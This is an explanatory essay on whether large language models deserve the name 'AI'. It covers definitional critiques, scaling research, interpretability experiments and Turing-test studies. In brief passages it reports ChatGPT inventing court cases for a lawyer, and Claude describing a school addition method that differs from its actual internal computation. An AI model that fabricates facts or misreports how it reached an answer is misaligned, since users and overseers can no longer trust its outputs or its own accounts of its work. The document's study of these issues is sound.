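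Using the name "AI" for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and hold conversations suggests that a single technology can do all three. Such a technology would have to learn very flexibly, so the name creates the impression of a general intelligence, although the evidence for it comes from largely unrelated products.

Chatbots make the impression much stronger. Bender draws on research in linguistics to argue that we understand language by working out what its author must have meant, which requires us to imagine a mind behind the words. We do this by reflex, even when a program produced the text. The classic case is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender argues that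 because chatbots and other products share the name "AI", salespeople can use the impression a chatbot makes to sell a quite different system.

Bender also denies that a better definition would solve the problem. Most definitions rely on human intelligence, which she considers ill-defined and based on race science and the idea that a single number can represent a person's abilities. Others rely on a vague similarity to people, which leaves unclear whether a system is AI if it does something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything that people can do. Bender declines to define the term and instead examines what people use it for. She argues that it names a research field, but also hides the labour of the people who produce and label training data and helps officials avoid responsibility for their decisions.

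This argument gives no reason to exclude LLMs in particular. Chess programs are on her list, and the argument would also exclude expert systems, since MYCIN had very little in common with Deep Blue. A critic who thinks that symbolic programs were real AI and LLMs are not therefore can't rely on Bender's argument.

Her claim that the systems are all separate is also less true than it used to be. Predicting protein shapes and matching faces usually still require specialised systems. But one LLM is flexible enough to translate a letter, summarise a contract and write a computer program, whether or not that flexibility amounts to intelligence.

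People already distinguish between the two possible definitions she offers. A system that can do anything people can do would be AGI. A system that does something only people could do before comes close to meeting Minsky's definition, which is loose but doesn't depend on measuring intelligence with a single number. For example, we can recognise that diagnosing an infection takes intelligence without knowing the doctor's IQ.

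Other critics have tried to define AI by its effects. Bender describes a disagreement between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the researcher Ali Alkhatib. Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether the task would take a person creative effort or training, whether the system's behaviour emerged indirectly, such as by learning from examples, and whether it makes decisions with some autonomy and flexibility. Alkhatib thinks such technical criteria miss the point, and describes AI as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" towards centralised power. His description may help someone decide whether to oppose a system, but it is a poor way to classify one, because the same face-matching program might count as AI at a border crossing but not in a family photo album.

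Bender's most useful recommendation is that people who discuss AI should say which technology they mean. A school considering an "AI tutor" needs to know whether the product is an LLM or a fixed set of exercises.

Changing the name might do less than some critics hope. Haigh blames the label for some of the trust that people place in chatbots, because fictional computers such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* are very rational. He gives the example of Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side challenged him, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for the decisions, and it made those up too. The label may have contributed to his mistake, but the case of ELIZA suggests that conversation can mislead people even when the label contributes little.

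### Willison's corrected reply

Willison had practical reasons for keeping the name "AI". He had spent a year writing about "large language models" and found that he had to explain that term in every article, which he didn't have to do with "AI". The longer term was also becoming less accurate as the models began to handle images as well as text, and some people were already saying "large multimodal models".

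Willison (2024) withdrew part of his argument in a replacement post, *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*. He apologised for suggesting that people who objected to the name were wasting their time, accepted that there were many good arguments against it, and said he had been uncomfortable with it himself. He had decided to "give in to the larger cultural momentum" and spend his time explaining what the systems could do, but he now called this a personal decision that others did not have to follow.

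The corrected version is easier to defend, but it is no longer a reply to Bender or Chiang. Someone can agree with all their criticisms and still use the term "AI" because readers know it, just as astronomers talk about sunrise.

### What researchers and policy documents mean by AI

Krafft and colleagues tried to find out what researchers themselves meant by AI. In 2019 they surveyed 98 AI researchers, recruited mostly through mailing lists, and asked whether six technologies were based on AI. The shares who at least somewhat agreed were:

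| Technology | Share who called it AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

The researchers agreed fairly well without being given a definition, except about the Roomba. This supports the usage test by showing that competent speakers can often apply the word consistently without being able to define it. But the list left out the most disputed cases. It had no chess program, expert system or straight-line forecast of house prices, and image generators and chatbots like today's did not yet exist.

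Krafft and colleagues then compared definitions, using Russell and Norvig's distinction between human standards and ideal, or rational, ones. Only 18 of the 98 researchers wrote a definition, and 72% of those definitions appealed to an ideal standard. In a second survey, of 86 researchers, 65% chose a definition of that kind as the best of four examples. They also examined 40 policy documents that governments, companies and other organisations had published since 2017. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it, and 57% of the definitions in the rest compared it with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the policy documents.

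Sorting the researchers' written definitions took a good deal of judgement, and the two people who did it agreed on only 56% of them before discussing their differences. The second survey is better evidence because the researchers chose for themselves.

By 2019, AI had become so closely identified with machine learning that a definition of it could leave out programs that had once represented the field. One of the example definitions, from the Alan Turing Institute, described AI as making computers do things that "require intelligence when done by humans", which is almost exactly what Minsky had said. But another, from Google, was "AI is computer programming that learns and adapts", which excludes Deep Blue and MYCIN.

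Krafft and colleagues worried that comparing AI with people would draw lawmakers' attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. This concern is still reasonable for licence plate readers, which do not seem very human, but it is less convincing for AI in general now that the best-known AI products converse in ordinary language.

### Does the label change people's judgements?

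Chiang and Haigh both assume that calling a system "artificial intelligence" affects what people believe about it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021). Most participants lived in the United Kingdom.

In the first experiment, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "machine learning" and "sophisticated statistical model", and rated what it described on scales from 1 to 5. People were more likely to attribute human characteristics, such as intentions, to "artificial intelligence" than to most of the others. They also rated it as more capable than "machine learning", an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model", but about as capable as a "computer program". The choice of term accounted for 18% of the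 variation in ratings of capability and 14% in ratings of human-likeness.

The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather, reading X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. The label made no significant difference to these judgments. The average rating for every term was within about 0.15 points of the rating for "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues suggest that the explicit comparison with a human may have led participants to think of every system simply as "not a human".

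The second experiment gave 622 people a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned him a machine part to check, and in the other it evaluated his performance from recordings of his customer calls. The experiment changed only the name of the system, or replaced it with a human manager. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" and thought its decisions fairer. A "sophisticated statistical model" received the best ratings of all the systems for evaluating Chris's performance, but the worst for assigning his work. The experiment found no effect of the name on answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

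These results partly support Chiang. People seem to see "artificial intelligence" as more human than many other kinds of system, and as more capable than a statistical model. But calling a system "applied statistics" wouldn't necessarily make people more cautious, since participants trusted the "statistical model" most when a computer was judging a person. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and participants knew almost nothing about the systems except their names, whereas people who use a chatbot every day can also judge it by its answers.

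## Large language models: are they only scaled-up statistics?

People who call LLMs "applied statistics" or "autocomplete" are describing how the programs work. If they conclude from this that LLMs are not AI, they are using the mechanism test. A common complaint that LLMs are only scaled-up machine learning combines three claims: that LLMs are machine learning, that they have improved only by getting bigger, and that they capture only surface patterns in text. LLMs are machine learning, because numbers learned in training determine their output. Size alone does not explain their improvement. Whether they capture only surface patterns is harder to answer, because researchers have found something deeper in some cases but not in others.

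### The training objective

Developers start with a network whose weights are random. Training adjusts the weights to make the following total, taken over a huge collection of text, as small as possible:

sum of −log p(next token | previous tokens)

The vertical bar means "given". The quantity −log p is zero if the network gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

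Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the next three tokens of a text. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. This total equals −ln 0.1, where 0.1 is the product of the three probabilities, so reducing the total makes the real text more probable. If a small change to the weights raises the middle probability from 0.25 to 0.4, the total falls to 1.83.

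Researchers call the average contribution per token the loss. Here it is 2.30 ÷ 3, or about 0.77. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.15, so the network was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

IBM's language models of the 1970s had the same objective. For a model that looks only at the previous word, the probabilities that minimise this total come directly from unsmoothed word-pair counts. An LLM therefore differs from a table of counts in how its network calculates p, not in its objective.

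### What a transformer adds to counting

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a kind of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Transformers deal with two weaknesses of counting word sequences. A table of counts treats every word as unrelated to every other, so its counts for "cat" don't help predict the words in a sentence about an ocelot. The table also lacks data for many sequences, as IBM's trigrams did, and longer contexts make the shortage far worse because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens.

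A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers along with the other weights. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar vectors, because the same later calculations then give good predictions for all of them. If the vector for "ocelot" is close to the one for "cat", what training has established about cats and chasing also affects predictions about ocelots, even in a sentence nobody has written before. The network also uses each token's position, so "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat" give different results.

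The next step, attention, moves information between tokens. Consider "The vase fell off the shelf and it", where the next word depends on what "it" refers to. The network calculates three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query for "it" with the key of each earlier token by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose that, after some rescaling, "vase" scores 2, "shelf" scores 1 and "fell" scores 0, and ignore the other words. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network mixes the three values in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector for "it", which now carries information mainly about the vase. As a formula, the mixture is

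sum of softmax(q · k / √d) × v

where q is the query, k and v are each token's key and value, d is the length of the keys, and softmax is the step that turns scores into weights.

Training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody writes a rule about pronouns. A model makes many such comparisons in parallel, some of which track grammar and others things that are harder to name. After attention, each vector passes through a small, ordinary neural network. The model repeats both steps, often for dozens of layers, then compares the last vector with a vector for each token in the vocabulary to get the probabilities.

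In Communications of the ACM, Haigh likens LLMs to the hidden Markov models of the 1980s, since both use huge amounts of training data to choose a plausible next word. The comparison is fair with respect to the objective. But a table of counts can only look up what it has stored or fall back on a shorter context, while a transformer has to calculate a prediction for contexts that weren't in its training data, which include almost every long one. We can't infer from the objective what kind of calculation training will produce.

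### What "next-word predictor" leaves out

After only this first stage of training, called pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the second stage, reinforcement learning, as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

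In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a score for each answer determines how the weights change. Suppose it makes four attempts at 17 × 24, and a checking program accepts only one of them, 408. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong ones get 0, so the average is 0.25. The right answer's reward is 0.75 above the average, and each wrong answer's is 0.25 below it. One common method raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers, in proportion to these differences. When no program can check the answer, as with a letter of condolence, the score may come from a second network trained on people's preferences.

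During pretraining, the model's probabilities estimate which token a human writer would have put next. After this stage, they determine what the model tends to produce, and training has pushed them towards answers that score well, including answers that appear nowhere in the original text. "Next-word predictor" still describes the form of the output correctly, because the software generates one token at a time, but it no longer describes all of the training.

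Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A transformer puts each token through the same number of layers, however hard the problem is. Writing out the steps gets around this limit, because each token the model produces goes back in as input. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model that has written "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" only needs to add the two results. Reinforcement learning can reward reasoning that leads to right answers, without anyone having to supply the steps.

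Developers also connect models to tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a short program, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from. Haigh observed that the original ChatGPT did not search the web and had no database of facts, but current systems often do search the web. A chatbot that answers a question by writing and running a program combines a statistical method with a symbolic one, so "only machine learning" is true of the LLM but not quite of the whole product.

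The first stage is more important than these additions can make it sound. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He treats prediction as equivalent to compression, because a token given a probability of 1/8 can be stored in three bits, and better predictions make the stored text shorter. He agrees with the critics that prediction is central to these systems, but he calls the result intelligence.

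### Do the gains come only from scale?

The "only scale" claim was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2020. That year Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who was working with OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* with nine colleagues. They found that loss fell along smooth curves as they increased the size of the network, the amount of data or the computing power, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For computing power, the curve was roughly

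loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

so using ten times as much multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The proportions of the network, such as its depth and width, made little difference within a wide range. OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, in the same year.

Even then, how developers used the computing power mattered. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two of the company's models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla took about as much computing power to train, but it had a quarter as many weights, was trained on nearly five times as much text, and did better on almost every test. Also in 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human feedback. People preferred the answers of one such model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original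 GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how much such improvements contribute. They first used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then modelled capability as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computing power, and b is the quality of the training methods, including the choice of data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Llama models, each with a fixed training recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing power needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

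On the same figures, better methods alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year. The leading models were gaining about 0.55, so the central estimate is that methods account for roughly half of the gain, but the uncertainty is large. Depending on which Llama family they used, Ho and colleagues got annual gains from methods of anywhere from a factor of one, which would mean no progress, to a factor of fifty. They also reduced each model to a single number, although some models are better at code and others at images.

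Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since put much more weight on methods than his 2020 paper might suggest. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

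He also compared models by their pretraining loss and by Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to a similar pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, and o3 had much more reinforcement learning.

| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
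| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

If capability depended only on how well a model predicts text, the scores in each of the first two rows should be close, and GPT-4.5 should have beaten o3. Radar Digital notes that the companies measure loss on different data and that capability test conditions varied, so small gaps may not mean much, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss.

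A defender of the "only scale" view could reply that reinforcement learning uses computing power too, so o3 may just be the result of scaling up the second stage. This is a good objection to reading too much into the table, but it works less well against Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a social media clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Someone replying in the same discussion points out that the figure covers "most" of the year's models, so the largest may have used more.

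The two causes are also hard to separate in principle. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help only in large training runs. In its invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. The gain in the large run depends on both the technique and the size of the run, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

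Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own capability index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that the change of method contributed to the faster growth, but doesn't prove it.

Pretraining is still improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed Pachocki's data as confirmation from a company that seldom publishes such figures. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model, which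 looks small compared with the difference in what the models can do.

OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own projects that it had kept out of the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why. The loss figures alone cannot show whether larger training runs or better methods caused the change.

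LLMs could not have improved as they did without enormous amounts of computing power, but other things improved them too. Even if scale alone explained their improvement, that would not be a reason to exclude them from AI unless it were also a reason to exclude chess computers, which owed much of their success to faster hardware.

### An octopus and a parrot

The best-known defence of the claim about surface patterns is a thought experiment. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to each message. Then it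 cuts the cable and answers A itself.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus does well at small talk. If A describes a home-made catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise that B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks urgently how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot work out anything useful, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as a speaker's intention to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

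Bender returned to the point a year later with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of the paper concerns other dangers of large models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in their training data, but the parrot became its most famous image.

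The octopus can't give useful advice, and it doesn't mean anything by what it sends. These two failures are easy to confuse. We can test whether an LLM can give useful advice, whereas Bender and Koller only assume the result in their story. A real LLM has also been trained on far more text than two people's conversation, including a lot of writing about bears. Even so, good advice wouldn't refute the claim about meaning, since Bender and Koller could say that the LLM had assembled the advice from the forms of other people's.

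A reader pointed out to Bender and Koller that public collections of computer code include tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. They conceded that a system able to interpret these tests would have some information about meaning as well as form. This concession has become more important because reinforcement learning on code supplies such information directly, by running the program and scoring the result. Many LLMs now train on images as well. Bender and Koller's original argument covers models trained only on text, and fewer and fewer commercial systems are trained that way.

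Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded to the parrot comparison in 2022 by tweeting, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender takes this as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined OpenAI's claims. The tweet is a weak argument because people learn words while they see, handle and want things, and Altman gave no reason to think this doesn't matter.

In a recent article, Bender applies the same idea to tests of reasoning. She suggests that a model that scores well may only be producing likely words, which its testers then interpret as reasoning. Haigh gives an example using the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant can then raise the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3 by switching to the remaining door. ChatGPT explained this perfectly.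 Haigh then wrote six versions, each with a word or two changed, in which switching didn't help, and ChatGPT recommended switching every time. In one version, the host opened a door to reveal the car, and ChatGPT still advised switching to a different closed door.

Someone who half remembered the puzzle might also give the standard answer too quickly, though probably not if they could see the car. Haigh's six puzzles are good evidence that ChatGPT at the time was matching the wording of a famous problem. They don't show that it did so with every problem, or that later models do. More tests of the same kind would not fully answer Bender either, because she questions how people interpret the output, and this is a reason to examine the calculations inside the model.

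### A board inside an Othello model

Kenneth Li and colleagues carried out such an examination in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The team trained a small transformer only to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or D3, with no rules or picture of a board.

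After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On the excluded games, its error rate was 0.02%. Memorisation therefore can't explain the result, but the model might still have used shortcuts that didn't involve a board.

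Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to identify the contents of each square from the activity inside the model. The probe misidentified 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% with an untrained model. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also altered the model's internal activity until the probe read one disc as having changed colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Judged against that board, they contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. This is strong evidence that the model used something like a board, even though it had been trained only on lists of moves.

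*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test using the same game. A person who understands Othello and has to learn something new about it, such as which positions favour black, will generalise according to what is on the board. To test whether models do the same, Vafa and colleagues gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained the models on a few examples. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A model that generalised according to the board should have given the same label to two different lists of moves that led to the same position, and often different labels to lists that led to different positions.

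The models did poorly. They tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, so they treated two different boards as alike if the same moves were available. The results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. The model had the information about the board that it needed to predict legal moves, but its training had rewarded only legal moves. When it had to learn something else, it relied more on which moves were legal than on the board.

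### Rhyme and addition inside Claude

Othello models are tiny and deal only with Othello. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial LLM. They built a more readable approximation of the network out of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to recognisable things, such as a particular word or the idea of Texas. They traced how features affected one another, then checked their findings by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

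In one experiment, the model had to add a second line to a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. A next-word predictor could instead write most of the line without regard to its ending and look for a rhyme only at the last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". They repeated the experiment on 25 poems, inserting a word of their own choice each time, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. The model still produced one token at a time, but its choices depended on a word several tokens ahead.

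The model added 36 and 59 by two main routes. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Some of the same features were active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number, a task that involves addition without a plus sign. The model had neither stored the whole sum nor used the method taught in schools. Yet when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

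These experiments count against the view that Claude only continues familiar strings of words, and also against taking its written explanations as a record of what it did. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those may have been the ones with the neatest mechanisms.

### Orbits without Newton

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. His law also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses did not cover. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

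Vafa and colleagues simulated many solar systems and trained a model about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 LLM, on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. If the model had already learned Newton's mechanics, these examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces well. But its predictions were poor, and the formula that best fit them was a nonsensical law of gravity. Different samples of solar systems gave different laws. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned a set of separate rules of thumb.

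Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found part of the explanation in the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and given each bin a token with a randomly initialised vector. At the start of training, the vectors for two neighbouring positions were therefore no more alike than those for two positions at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly corrected this. The finished model represented a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud of points, and a model that cannot represent distances accurately can hardly find a law that depends on them.

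Liu and colleagues first gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. They then limited its input to the last few positions. In Newton's mechanics, over short time steps, the next position depends only on the current one and the one before it. A model with a long record of positions can continue the curve, but one with only the last few has to calculate how the planet's motion is changing. With this limit, the model's internal activity came to represent the Newtonian force.

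So transformers can represent Newton's law, and the earlier failure was not an inevitable result of training a model to predict. But Liu and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they chose a restriction that suits Newtonian physics. Developers of commercial LLMs generally make the context longer, and they still divide text into tokens. Vafa and colleagues' warning that accurate predictions do not guarantee that a model has learned the law behind them therefore still applies to models trained in the standard way. Neither orbit model had read any text, so the experiments are weaker evidence about LLMs, whose training data includes many explanations of gravity.

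### Is the mechanism already known?

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that none of this is needed to explain what LLMs do. His letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, replies to an article that inferred human-level intelligence from LLMs' behaviour. He writes that we attribute intelligence to other people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour. We do have another explanation for LLMs, because engineers built them and know that they work by the "statistical optimization of token prediction". On his account, someone who wanted to show that an LLM was intelligent would have to find behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

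But "token prediction" names the training objective, or part of it, and the same objective can produce very different mechanisms. The term fits both a model that looks for a rhyme at the last moment and one that settles on "rabbit" a line earlier. Lindsey and colleagues could not have deduced the two routes for addition from the loss formula. Vannacci grants that the steps behind a particular output are hard to retrace, but he treats this as a matter of complexity, even though the dispute is about those steps.

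His standard also conflicts with McDermott's point about Deep Blue, that any real explanation of intelligence breaks it down into unintelligent steps. A full account of human neurons would leave nothing for intelligence to explain. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from human beings, so they count as intelligent whatever the explanation turns out to be. But every machine would still fail his standard, because engineers know the principles on which all machines work. The mechanism of a chess program or theorem prover explains everything it does. Vannacci is writing about intelligence and AGI, and if his standard were used as a test for AI, no system would qualify.

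### Which mechanism would an AI need?

Experiments can show whether a particular model internally represents a game board or a consistent law of gravity, but not whether AI must have such representations, because researchers have never agreed on a mechanism that defines AI. Anyone who uses the mechanism test has to choose which mechanism to require, and each choice counts a different set of older programs as AI.

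LLMs easily meet the requirement that AI learn from data. They less clearly meet Pei Wang's requirement that a system keep adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, because most LLMs' weights stay fixed after training. LLMs can use new information within a conversation, but whether that satisfies Wang's requirement depends on how strictly one reads it.

If AI requires explicit reasoning, LLMs are harder to classify than the Logic Theorist was. They now write out long chains of reasoning, many of them valid. But Claude's account of its own addition shows that the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, so a critic who requires the visible reasoning to be the real mechanism has grounds to doubt that LLMs qualify.

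LLMs are least likely to satisfy everyone on the requirement of understanding, in Bender and Koller's sense of connecting words with the world and with a speaker's intentions. The older programs did not meet this requirement either, so it gives no reason to single out LLMs.

If a system must have an accurate model of the world to count as AI, researchers would have to test LLMs one subject at a time, and the same LLM might pass on one subject and fail on another.

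## Large language models: does what they can do make them AI?

The task test concerns what a machine does, not how it does it, so people can apply it to an LLM before researchers agree on what happens inside the model. But they have to choose the tasks, and the most famous candidate, holding a conversation, turned out to be easier to fake than it looks.

### Turing's game and ELIZA's rules

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so in 1950 he replaced it with one based on a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which one is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In the version people use now, the interrogator only has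 to tell the machine from the person.

Turing expected the machine to try to pass as human. In his example, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The machine waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. He predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

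Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA showed how little a conversation can demand of a machine. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for keywords, picked the one that Weizenbaum had ranked highest, and looked up a pattern and a template for the reply. One pattern was

(any words) you (any words) me

and its template was

What makes you think I (the words between "you" and "me") you?

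If the user typed "It seems that you bore me", the program copied "bore" into the template and asked, "What makes you think I bore you?" The rule would have worked just as well for a made-up verb such as "florp", because the program had no information about what either word meant. When it found no keyword, it replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had mentioned earlier.

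Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant of them. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and so credited the program with understanding it lacked. Asking it whether a boat is bigger than a teacup would have exposed this at once. ELIZA showed that a friendly chat is weak evidence of what is producing the replies, although probing questions could still be informative.

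### GPT-4.5 against real people

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run Turing's game with LLMs several times, with ELIZA as a comparison. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used a design closer to Turing's, in which each judge talked with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the human. Jones and Bergen ran this experiment on two separate groups of people.

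The table gives the share of games in which judges took each partner for a human.

| Year and design | Best LLM | ELIZA | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | GPT-4, 49.7% | 22% | 66% |
| 2024, one partner | GPT-4, 54% | 22% | 67% |
| 2025, two partners at once | GPT-4.5, 73% | 23% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |

In the 2025 design, a judge who couldn't tell the person from the machine would pick the machine as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 much more often than that. They picked LLaMa-3.1, an LLM from Meta, 56% of the time, roughly as often as they picked the people it played against.

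Both models had instructions to play a particular human character. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that without these instructions, the rate at which GPT-4.5 fooled judges fell to 36%, and LLaMa-3.1's fell to 38%. Both rates still meet Turing's prediction because judges were wrong more than 30% of the time, but the drop shows how much the result depended on playing a character.

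Bergen made a similar point in Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. The models won by making the mistakes a person would make, as Turing's imaginary machine did in its sum, and he thought the test was increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". In 2023, judges mostly explained their decisions by citing writing style (35%) and social or emotional traits (27%), which fits his view.

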